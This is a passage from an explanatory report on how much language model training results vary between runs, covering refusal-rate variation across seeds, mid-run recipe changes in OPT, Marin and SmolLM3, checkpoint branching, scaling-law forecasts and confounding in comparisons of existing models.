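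A model's overall compliance rate depends more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the average rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the uncertainty ranges are wide (12% to 70% for the recipe). So a developer could change the pretraining data and get a model that refuses more often on average, but be unable to predict which prompts it will refuse.

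The two reruns with the original seed suggest that the seed itself is not special. They correlated with the original model and with each other at an average of 0.844. Rounding differences made the weights diverge from the first step onward. By the end, the distance between a rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two models from different seeds, while the loss on held-out text stayed about as close as it was among the released runs. On harmless prompts, the small advantage of sharing a seed reversed, with models correlating at 0.819 if they had the same pretraining seed and 0.851 if they had different ones. These results come from one seed of one recipe. On that evidence, running the same seed again without deterministic software gives most of the variation needed for a statistical repeat.

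The labels are a weak point because the automatic judge missed many refusals. An audit reduced the estimated average compliance rate from 53% to 28%. If the judge repeated the same mistakes on nearly identical models, it would make them look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels still showed a higher correlation between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. The difference was 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels.

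More seriously, the result holds only when the safety training stays the same. The researchers replaced the safety examples in post-training with an equal number from other public collections. Refusals by models trained on the old and new examples correlated at only 0.558, even though the models came from the same pretraining run. The correlation was 0.811 for different pretraining runs with the same safety training, so changing the safety data altered the pattern of refusals more than repeating the pretraining did. Nearly all of the drop came from one source of test prompts, whose matching training examples were among those removed. On the remaining prompts, the correlation was 0.821.

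### How often one model per recipe gives the wrong order

When Chang and colleagues compared average compliance rates using one model per recipe, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of the comparisons. A short calculation from the spread between recipes (3.5 points) and the error of a single model (3.44 points) gives nearly the same share. It assumes that both quantities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, for now, treats 3.44 and 3.5 as equal.

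If we train one model with each of two randomly chosen recipes, the observed difference is the true difference plus the difference between the two models' errors. The order reverses only if the error difference has the opposite sign from the true difference and is larger in size. The signs are opposite half the time, and the error difference is larger half the time because both differences have the same spread. The chance of getting the order wrong is ½ × ½ = 25%.

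When the spreads differ, the general formula is

P(wrong order) = (1/π) arctan(σₑ / σᵣ)

where σₑ is the error of each recipe's estimate and σᵣ the standard deviation of the true averages. The actual figures give (1/π) arctan(3.44/3.5), or 24.7%. The study's own normal calculation, which starts from the differences observed between the recipes, gave 25.7%. The measured share may be slightly low because the researchers used each recipe's six-model average as the correct answer, and that average includes the model being compared.

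The risk of ranking two recipes in the wrong order depends heavily on how far apart they are. If their true averages differ by 3 points, comparing one model from each will give the wrong order about 27% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if they differ by 10. In the measured comparisons, recipes less than a point apart came out in the wrong order 45% of the time, and those at least 8 points apart did so 0.6% of the time.

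More models reduce the error, but it matters which part of training a developer repeats. The error has two sources, the pretraining run, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the post-training seed, with about 2.1. For a number n of pretrained models, each post-trained with m seeds, the standard error is

σₑ = √(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(nm))

Post-training one of these models took about 30 chip-hours, and pretraining it took about 745. Repeating only the post-training therefore uses much less compute, but increasing m never reduces the first term. Four post-training seeds on one pretrained model leave an error of 2.93 points, compared with 2.43 for two pretrained models with one post-training seed each. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 12 pretrained models, and even then roughly 9% of random pairs of recipes would be ranked in the wrong order. A frontier developer with a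 single pretrained model can repeat the post-training to see how much its results vary, but every repeat will share the same chance effects from pretraining.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

For some abilities, results from repeated training runs cluster around two values, because a run either acquires the ability or does not. Averages and standard deviations describe these results less well than results that cluster around one value.

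Retraining small models from the start affects an old argument about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models get larger. Some researchers think that an ability becomes learnable at a certain size. Others blame all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the probability of a run acquiring the ability often changes steadily with size. A graph with one run per size can then show a jump because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

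Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size (three layers, or two of the parallel units called attention heads in each layer), the results split into a low and a high group, and the high group gradually grew as model size increased. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's largest loss on any single token, so it did not come from the scoring.

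An invented example shows how the jump arises. Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 90%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Adding mathematics data while keeping the model size fixed could have the same result. The recipe effect would be an average gain of 17 points, but individual models would gain either 85 points or nothing, and a run that would have succeeded without the new data might now fail.

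Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Test sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Most of the 80 six-layer models followed the grammatical rule perfectly, but some followed the word-order rule and scored 0%. A few did so even when all the surrounding training sentences favoured the grammatical rule. This is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the examples fitted both rules and the seed determined which one a model learned.

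Their experiment with larger models is less direct, because they could not afford to repeat the pretraining. They took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the models with half a billion weights split into a group that scored almost nothing and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer with a letter. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 models learned to do so.

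The split was not visible in the training loss. Across the 80 models, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while the distribution of loss on MMLU questions alone had two. Matching overall loss therefore does not show that two runs have the same abilities.

### Whether frontier models would vary as much

None of these models is close to the frontier. Each run by Madaan and colleagues took about 9×10²¹ calculations, by the usual approximation of six calculations per weight for every token. That is less than a fifty-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A frontier developer could fairly object that results vary between runs because the models are small, and that repeated runs of a larger model would give similar results.

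There is a good theoretical reason to expect larger models to differ less between training runs. Models that predicted text perfectly would all give the same probabilities, and larger models come closer to perfect prediction. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, as expected, their larger models became similar to each other faster late in training. However, their largest model had only 410 million weights, and the convergence was weakest on rare words. Many of the prompts that worry safety researchers are also unusual, so convergence on ordinary text may not extend to them.

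Abilities that split small models can also become reliable in larger ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with 10% MMLU questions, the half-billion-weight models split into two groups, but all the models with 1.5 billion weights learned the answer format. If a failed run scores l, a successful one h, and the chance of success is p, the standard deviation between runs is approximately

(h − l) √(p(1 − p))

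The standard deviation of scores across runs is greatest when half the runs succeed, and it falls towards zero as the success rate, p, approaches 1. If failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 100, the standard deviation is 50 points at p = 0.5 and about 10 points at p = 0.99.

But the formula also implies that larger models vary more as p rises from zero to a half. In the question-forming experiment, three-layer models all scored around 70%, and the split appeared only with six layers. A frontier model would be far beyond the threshold for answering with a letter, but it could be near the threshold for some harder task. Developers are particularly interested in the hardest tasks their models can just manage, and a second run may differ most on those tasks. Nobody has tested this with repeated runs at frontier scale.

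Large developers also use very large batches, which make each gradient less noisy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* suggests this as a reason for its steady results, but the seed comparison did not test batch size separately. The evidence for the opposite trend is equally weak. Both outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, which fits the idea that bigger models are more prone to sudden jumps in the loss. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a frontier developer would probably notice such a jump and intervene.

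Chang and colleagues directly tested, over a small range of sizes, how sharing a pretraining run affects refusals. They predicted that the effect would shrink as models grew. They measured it as the correlation between models from the same run minus the correlation between models from different runs of the same recipe. This gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, so it was smallest in the largest models but did not fall steadily. When the researchers counted harmful responses instead of non-refusals, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. On harmless prompts it hardly changed. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the measure, and extrapolating from these three sizes would be a poor way to predict the effect in a model a thousand times larger.

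Post-training is another reason for caution about extrapolating in either direction. Madaan and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, and Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning. None of these studies repeated reinforcement learning across pretraining runs. It could amplify early differences between runs, or reduce them if a strong enough reward pushed every run towards the same behaviour.

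The evidence is best for the claim that loss and broad averages vary little, which holds from 14 million to seven billion weights with only a few exceptions. The evidence on refusals stops at a billion weights. Someone could extend it to seven billion by giving the ten models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained the same safety training and comparing their answers. That would cost a small fraction of what the pretraining did, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the saved checkpoints from those runs were not publicly available.

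## What the records of large runs show: changes, restarts and replays

The researchers who repeated small runs chose each recipe in advance and kept it unchanged throughout training. Large runs last for weeks or months, and engineers often change the recipe partway through because the loss jumps, they find a bug or more chips become available. A few developers have published detailed accounts of such changes, but none concerns a frontier model. The most fully documented of these runs, Marin 32B, used about 1/400 of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

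### What engineers changed, and on what evidence

Many mid-run changes are a response to a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. An early example is OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint when the loss rose and did not come back down. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled. Hardware failures also caused at least 35 manual restarts.

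The engineers chose their restart points using internal measurements that tended to become abnormal at the same time as the loss. The loss recovered after they cut the learning rate, but in some cases the restart alone might have been enough. They report no comparison run that restarted from the same checkpoint with the old learning rate.

Recovery after a change is weak evidence that the change worked, because many spikes fade without help. In the experiments for *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, all the spikes disappeared within a few steps. Engineers tend to step in when a run looks worst, so the run would often improve somewhat whatever they did.

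Other changes have little to do with how the model is doing. Marin, a project started at Stanford University, trains language models in public. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project usually starts with a solid recipe and adapts it during the run. Marin divides the run behind its eight-billion-weight model into five phases, none planned in advance. When the team got a larger set of chips, after about 2.7 trillion tokens, it tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate. It began to lower the learning rate when data ran short, raised it again when it found it had more time, and lowered it once more when time ran short.

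Some of the changes corrected mistakes. The team noticed that it had been using an outdated setting for encoding word positions, and fixed it in the same phase in which it changed the batch size and learning rate. It reports no second full run without these changes, so their separate effects are unknown.

The 32-billion-weight model began with much the same recipe, but its loss spiked far more often. The Marin team recalls that some outsiders thought the run was already doomed, while others said privately that it was probably fine. The team had noticed that spikes usually followed large gradients, so at about step 56,400 it lowered the cap on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 it added a cap on the size of the weight update, then accidentally left this second cap off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 the team could no longer control the spikes.

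Marin then tried several ways of continuing from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Rebuilding the optimizer's state kept the run stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. When the team tried a different optimizer, the loss eventually began to climb. Finally the team added QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities compared in attention so that they cannot grow too large. The loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again in that phase, which lasted another 80,000 steps.

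This is better evidence than OPT's because all the attempts started from the same weights. It supports the claim that QK-Norm rescued this model, but it does not show that a 32-billion-weight model needs QK-Norm. Marin points out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

When Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, restarted training SmolLM3 in 2025, it could compare the model with the run of an older, smaller one. According to the company's *Smol Training Playbook*, SmolLM3, with three billion weights, had reached about one trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but the model scored lower on tests than the older one, with 1.7 billion weights, had at the same point in training. The engineers suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer between chips, which the older model had not needed.

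To test this, the engineers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on the SmolLM3 recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a higher loss and lower scores. It split each layer across two chips, and the software had given both chips the same random seed, so the two halves of each layer started with correlated weights. The engineers fixed the bug, confirmed that the two versions now matched, and restarted SmolLM3's training from the beginning.

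Hugging Face had already used tensor parallelism in its preliminary experiments with models of three billion weights, and the results had made sense. Every model in those experiments had the same fault, so the fault became apparent only in a comparison with a model trained differently.

Restarting a run from the beginning discards work but leaves a finished model with one recipe from the first step. If developers restart from a later checkpoint instead, they keep the earlier work, but the history is more complicated and parts of it may be missing from the finished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of a family of open models, reports that 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase of the largest run, and 35% of those in the second, happened on branches that the developers later discarded. Someone who saw only the checkpoints leading to the finished model would think the run had gone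 much more smoothly than it did.

### The recipe as a decision rule

When engineers react to what they see, a list of settings is no longer a full description of the recipe. They are following a decision rule, which can be written as

cₜ = π(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, including the loss, test scores, hardware failures and remaining budget. The settings for the next step are cₜ, and π is the rule that chooses those settings from the history. In the repeated small runs, the settings depended only on the step number.

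If another team attempts a statistical repeat of Marin 32B with a new seed and copies the final settings, it will train with QK-Norm and the tighter gradient cap from the first step. The new run will probably have few spikes, and it will not include the 80,000 steps that the original trained without QK-Norm.

If the team copies the exact sequence of changes, it will start without QK-Norm and add it at step 80,000, whatever the loss is doing. It will also turn off the second cap for a few thousand steps, because Marin did so by accident. But with a new seed, the loss might start rising uncontrollably at step 50,000, and the team would have to train a failing model for another 30,000 steps. Or the loss might stay stable, in which case the changes would serve no purpose.

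Copying the rule means adding QK-Norm only if milder measures fail, which could happen at step 50,000, at step 120,000 or never. Copying the sequence and copying the rule produce the same run only in an exact repeat, where consistent engineers would see the same history and make the same decisions.

To measure how well Marin's way of training works on average, another team would have to follow the same rule for making decisions during the run, but nobody wrote that rule down. It relied partly on outside advice and on the confidence the team had gained from an 8-billion-parameter run that was stable without QK-Norm. Even the original team could not easily follow it again, because they now know what solved the problem.

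Some developers do use explicit rules for part of the work. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the software behind a 300-billion-weight model skips the update when a spike occurs and puts the data back at random into later batches. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier open model, reports going back to a checkpoint only for wide spikes, which last longer and do more damage than narrow ones. Another team could copy rules like these if it knew exactly how the developers distinguished wide spikes from narrow ones.

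Medical researchers deal with a similar problem in adaptive clinical trials, which can change while they are under way. They might drop a dose that seems useless, or stop the trial early if the drug clearly works. Before the first patient enrols, they write into the protocol when they will look at the results and what would trigger each change. Statisticians can then simulate the trial thousands of times to see how often a useless drug would pass. They check this because repeated testing makes false positives more likely. If researchers test at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stop at the first positive result, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing.

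AI developers could also write down in advance what would make them lower the learning rate or change the data. That would make the procedure repeatable and show which later decisions they had improvised. They would still lack an equivalent of the many patients and the control group that allow a clinical trial to measure an effect. Nor could they plan for every surprise. A protocol for Marin 32B, for example, would probably not have covered someone accidentally turning off a safeguard.

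Changing a run in response to its results also makes it harder to tell whether mathematics data helps. Hugging Face advises developers to consider adding better mathematics data if mathematics scores stop improving while other scores still rise. While training SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3, it created new mathematics and programming datasets after the model fell behind its targets.

In an invented example, two runs follow this rule, and extra mathematics data always adds 3 points. One run is heading for a score of 55, so its engineers add mathematics and it ends at 58. The other is heading for 62, gets no extra mathematics and ends at 62. Someone comparing the finished models would conclude that extra mathematics lowers the score by 4 points. Doctors call this problem confounding by indication. Patients who receive a drug often do worse than those who don't, because doctors give it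 to sicker patients.

The rule affects even a proper experiment. If adding mathematics data makes the loss spike and the engineers respond by lowering the learning rate, the measured effect of the recipe includes the effect of that change. A developer may want to know this combined effect, since its engineers would respond in practice, but it differs from the effect of the data alone.

### Replaying the same data from a different checkpoint

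Engineers can run controlled comparisons on a full-size model by starting from a saved checkpoint. They can replay the run unchanged, or make a branch by changing one thing. Google did this in 2022 with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, whose loss spiked roughly 20 times. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), a spike did not return when the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike.

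At this point it would be natural to blame the skipped text, which might have been corrupted or very unusual. But the engineers later fed the same batches to the model, and there was still no spike. The results were:

| State of the model | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, just before the spike | Original batches | Spike |
| Original run, about 100 steps earlier | Later batches, after skipping 200–500 | No spike |
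| Repaired run, at a later point | The skipped batches | No spike |

The spike seems to have needed both a particular set of batches and a particular state of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. The data could not have caused it alone, because the model later processed the same data without a spike. The model's state was not enough either, since the spike disappeared when the engineers changed the data.

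The argument assumes that the spike would have come back if the engineers had replayed the run unchanged. Without bit-exact replay, this is uncertain. A small rounding difference might be enough to avoid the spike, and the engineers would then wrongly conclude that the skipped batches had caused it.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which studies the effect of storing numbers with fewer digits, gives another reason to watch a branch for longer. In its experiments, fast spikes depended strongly on individual tokens and their context, but skipping the batches that triggered them delayed the next failure by only a small number of steps. An engineer who stopped watching too soon would think that skipping the data had solved the problem. Marin's rebuilt optimizer state also seemed to work for a few thousand steps.

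The PaLM test is also relevant to the mathematics question. If the same batches can disrupt a model at one point in training but not at another, the benefit of a dataset may depend on when the model trains on it.

### Using branches to compare training data

Developers now use branches to choose the data for the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls towards zero. Test scores and loss usually improve during a cooldown even if the data stay the same. A branch with new data therefore needs a control, a second branch from the same checkpoint that keeps the old data.

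Marin ran short cooldowns of this kind for its eight-billion-weight model. The control used only the original mixture, and other branches replaced about 30% of it with sources that developers generally consider high quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia. These branches predicted similar text better than the control but scored no higher on tasks. The team thinks the replaced web pages contained more multiple-choice questions and other useful formats. When it used 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers, most branches improved on both measures.

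The team had left some synthetic mathematics data out of its first cooldown, so it later continued training the resulting model for a short time with that data and FLAN added. The score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 50.9% to 61.1%. This suggests the mathematics data helped, but Marin reports no matching run without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

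For the 32-billion-weight model, Marin ran two complete cooldowns, called Bison and Mantis, from the same checkpoint at step 160,000. Each lasted 32,000 steps and used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the total used to train the released model. In Bison, the team found that the training data contained test questions from GSM8K and that its shuffling method was putting related texts close together. For Mantis, it replaced the contaminated mathematics data, raised mathematics datasets from about 5% to 15% of the mixture, and used a better shuffling method.

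Mantis scored 69.1% on GSM8K, compared with 54.7% for Bison. The score rose from 10.4% to 15.3% on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and from 29.3% to 42.7% on HumanEval, a programming test. The gains on GSM8K and HumanEval are far larger than the chance differences that Madaan and colleagues' seven-billion-weight models would suggest, although those models were much weaker. The average over 19 tests rose by only 2.2 points.

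But the cause of the gains is uncertain because the team changed several things at once. The contaminated questions had a different format from the standard test, and Marin thinks that training on them made Bison worse at the standard version. Part of the improvement on GSM8K may therefore come from removing bad data rather than adding good data. The team also added educational Python code to Mantis at around step 174,000, which could explain much of the gain on HumanEval. Separating the effects of just the shuffle and the mathematics data would take four cooldowns, one for each combination of old and new, and would use about two-thirds as many tokens as the whole run.

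Shorter branches are much cheaper. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face took a checkpoint at around seven trillion tokens and trained branches on 50 billion more, less than 0.5% of the full run. On a run as expensive as Grok 4's, a branch of that relative length would cost about $2 million. One branch tested a dataset called MegaMath, using a mix of 60% MegaMath and 40% earlier data. The main run used MegaMath alongside several other new datasets in a stage of two trillion tokens, so the branch tested it over far fewer tokens and as a larger share of the mix.

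### What happens before the fork

A branch measures the effect of a change on one particular checkpoint. If wₖ stands for the weights and the optimizer's state at step k, where the branches separate, that effect is

d(wₖ) = E[y(a) | wₖ] − E[y(∅) | wₖ]

As before, y(a) is the score with the change and y(∅) is the score without it. The average E now covers only chance events after step k, so a developer can estimate it by running several branches with different seeds. Marin ran one branch with the change and one without.

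This is the closest anyone can get to the run-specific cause for a full-size model. The released Marin 32B came from the checkpoint at step 160,000, and Bison shows one way the same model could have turned out with other data. Measuring the recipe effect of a late change would require more, because that effect is the average of d(wₖ) over all the checkpoints the recipe might have produced by step k. Two branches from one checkpoint cannot show whether another seed would have produced a model that gained less from the same mathematics data.

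A branch also cannot undo what the model learned before the fork. Mathematics made up 3% of SmolLM3's early data, so by seven trillion tokens the model had trained on roughly 210 billion tokens of it, counting repeats. The MegaMath branch tested whether a different and larger supply would improve a model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics. It could not show how the model would have turned out with no mathematics data, or with more of it from the start.

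The available checkpoints also limit where a branch can start. Marin kept permanent checkpoints of its eight-billion-weight model only every 20,000 steps and deleted the ones in between. Branching earlier takes more compute because more of the run remains to be trained, and a branch from the first step repeats the whole run. Kwok and colleagues found that small networks are easiest to push onto a different path early in training, when branching takes the most compute.

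## Substitutes for repeating a large run

Researchers who cannot afford to repeat a large run, or to branch from its early steps, turn to cheaper comparisons. They train small models, compare models that other people have already trained, run experiments inside a single training run, or calculate, without retraining, the effect of removing data. König and colleagues argue that each method saves computation but requires extra assumptions, some of which cannot be tested.

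### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences to classify what can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains one small model with added mathematics data and one without, sees a gain of 4 points on a reasoning test, and concludes that the mathematics data would also help its frontier model. In the table, β̂ is the measured gain, and β is the gain the same comparison would show with unlimited repetitions. The recipe effect, τ, is the average gain the change causes. A prime marks a substitute, so ψ′ is a small-scale version of the recipe ψ, and a′ and y′ are substitutes for the treatment and the outcome.

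| Validity | What must hold | How the developer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | β̂ ≈ β | The two models differ by 4 points because of their seeds |
| Internal | β = τ | The model with mathematics also trained for longer, and the extra training produced the gain |
| External | τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ) | Mathematics data helps small models but not large ones |
| Construct | τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ), and the same for y′ | The developer fine-tuned on mathematics instead of adding it to pretraining, or the test measures arithmetic rather than reasoning |

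Training more pairs of small models would make the first mistake unlikely, but the other three would be as likely as before.

### Small models and scaling laws

Researchers train a proxy model with the large model's recipe but far less compute, adjusting settings such as the learning rate for its size. They can train many proxy models and control what differs between them, so their conclusions about small models are usually sound. The weakness is external validity, because experiments on small models, however many, cannot show that a result holds for a large one.

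When an outcome changes with size in a regular way, researchers can fit a scaling law to the small models and extend it. OpenAI used this formula in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and c is a floor that the loss would not fall below with any amount of compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows.

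In an invented example, three small models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² calculations reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second lowers it by 0.16, which is four-fifths as much. If each further tenfold increase brought four-fifths of the previous improvement, the remaining improvements would add up to 0.64, and the loss would approach 1.70. A run with 10²⁶ calculations should then reach about 1.96.

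If the third model had been slightly unlucky and reached 2.35, each improvement would seem to be three-quarters of the last, the floor would move up to 1.90, and the forecast would become 2.04. An error of 0.01 in one small run would therefore change the forecast by 0.08. Using many more than three runs, as developers do, helps, but the forecast still becomes less certain the further they extend the curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some of the larger pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them.

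Some forecasts of this kind have been very accurate. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, using only models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate. According to König and colleagues, DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from proxy models that used 1,000 times less compute. Companies have less reason to publish forecasts that failed, so these two cases do not show how often the method works.

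*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a more systematic test from particle physics. Researchers fitted a law to the losses from 136 combinations of compute and model size, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the forecast, and the average error was 0.26%. Even the largest of these runs used less than a millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

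To apply this to the mathematics question, a developer could fit one curve to small models trained with the mathematics and another to small models trained without it. The gap between the curves at full size would be an estimate of the recipe effect on the loss. But the errors in both forecasts would have to be smaller than the gap. With a loss near 2, an average error of 0.26% is about 0.005, and a useful dataset might change the overall loss by less than that.

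Proxy models are also less reliable when the training recipe changes, as it does when mathematics is added. Besides the scaling laws that stopped holding when the data mix changed, König and colleagues cite work by Jiachen Wang and colleagues in which small runs no longer identified the best data once other training settings differed. Even the basic laws depend on how researchers run the small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts that Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced disagreements between the scaling laws of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams to small-scale experiments. A later survey found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable.

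One response is to include the data mix in the scaling law. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for data quality and how often the data repeat. It predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to seven billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. The new mixtures used different sampling weights, which is probably a smaller change than adding a kind of text that no pilot run contained.

Prediction errors can be much larger. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, compared with about 5% for the models in the fit. The paper describes this as a success. That accuracy may be good enough for deciding how much data to buy, but an 8% error would hide any modest effect of new data.

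Abilities that appear only above a certain size are even harder to study with small models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained models of four sizes, replacing a small part of the training data with school mathematics problems. Only models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve such problems. A developer that had tested the data only on the smallest model, which had 179 million weights, would have concluded that the data was useless.

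The loss can give some warning of such thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. A developer that knows this value can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. However, someone must first have trained a model that crossed the threshold, because models below it do not show where it lies. The loss is also an incomplete guide, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment with MMLU questions showed.

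### Cheaper treatments and tests

Some researchers keep the large model and replace the treatment with one that takes less compute. They might fine-tune a finished model on new data instead of pretraining another model with that data included. This avoids having to extrapolate from smaller models, but it threatens construct validity because a model may respond differently to the same text after pretraining than during it.

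To estimate how much private text a model remembers from pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the text several times and then try to extract it. But in pretraining, a model typically sees a document once, and it tends to forget documents from early in the run. König and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning experiments overestimate how much private data leaks from pretraining. A developer relying on these results might accept a worse model in exchange for unnecessary privacy protection.

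Fine-tuning, like a branch started late in the run, would show how concentrated training on mathematics affects a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens.

Researchers also replace expensive tests with cheaper ones, for example by estimating a benchmark score from a small selection of its questions. König and colleagues cite recent work in which such estimates failed for the best-performing models, which frontier developers care about most.

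### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can study the models that companies have already spent billions of dollars training, instead of training new ones. They collect the published details of many models, such as size, amount of data and test scores, and look for patterns. Unlike small proxies, this gives evidence about full-size models. But nobody assigned the training recipes at random, so a pattern that seems to come from one part of the recipe may be caused by another difference between the models.

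Suppose four models from 2024 all score 50 on a reasoning test, and four from 2026 all score 70. One of the 2024 models and three of the 2026 models were trained on extra mathematics. The models with extra mathematics average 65 and the others average 55, so the mathematics appears to add 10 points, even though models from the same year score the same with or without it.

The year a model was built is a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in architecture, optimizer, data and post-training at once. In König and colleagues' example, newer models need much less compute to reach a given score. Better architecture might explain that, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble the tests.

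In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt fine-tuned every model in their sample on data relevant to the test before comparing them. If newer models are ahead partly because they have had more practice with that kind of question, giving all the models the same practice should reduce their lead. According to König and colleagues, the study shows that training for the test is an important cause of the apparent gains in efficiency. They add that, after fine-tuning, the scores measure how well each model adapts to the test rather than what it learned in pretraining.

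A researcher could limit the comparison to models from the same year, but this leaves few models and does not remove the other differences between companies. Many developers keep their data mix secret, so the researcher cannot adjust for it. If mathematics data helps some model families more than others, an average over all of them may be wrong for the model being studied.

Selective publication adds another bias. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (cited by König and colleagues) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If the scores of ten equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above the average. A company that tests ten versions will therefore seem to have a better recipe than a company that tests one, even if the recipes are equally good.

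### When separate laboratories agree

Suppose five laboratories add mathematics data to their own training recipes and all five see reasoning improve. If the data had no effect and each laboratory had an even chance of seeing a gain by luck, the chance of all five seeing one would be 1 in 32. A bug in one laboratory's software could not explain all five gains either.

The calculation assumes that the five results are independent, but laboratories' results rarely are. The laboratories collect many of the same web pages, read the same papers and use the same tests. If all five added test-like questions to their training data in the same year, those questions could explain every gain, and a sixth laboratory that did the same would provide little further evidence. Laboratories that saw no gain might not have published anything.

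Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. A comparison of existing models may be confounded, while an experiment with small models may not apply to large ones. If both suggest that mathematics data helps, that conclusion would be wrong only if the two problems happened to produce the same error. König and colleagues recommend using several research strategies in parallel where possible, but they warn that combining strategies within one study can add their problems together.

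Laboratories can also produce models with similar abilities using different recipes. If a second laboratory's model reasons just as well without extra mathematics in its training, the extra mathematics is not necessary for that level of reasoning, though it might still be the reason the first laboratory's model reached that level.

### Experiments inside one run

A single training run uses an enormous number of documents, and for some purposes each document can serve as a separate case. A researcher could flip a coin for each of 10,000 new documents and add only those that come up heads to the training data. After the run, the researcher compares the model's average loss on the two groups. Because only the coin decided which documents were included, a lower loss on the included group shows that the model retained something from those documents.

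With thousands of documents in each group, chance differences between the groups are small. The result applies to this particular model and may depend on its seed and its engineers' decisions. Another run of the same recipe might memorise more or less.

Researchers who audit privacy use a version of this method. They write texts called canaries and randomly include some of them in training, then use the finished model to guess which ones were included. If the canaries left no trace in the model, each guess has a 50% chance of being right. With 100 canaries, 70 or more correct guesses would happen by luck only about four times in 100,000. Auditors can calculate this probability directly, so they don't need a second model for comparison.

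Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the idea by placing ten experiments in the same training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens.

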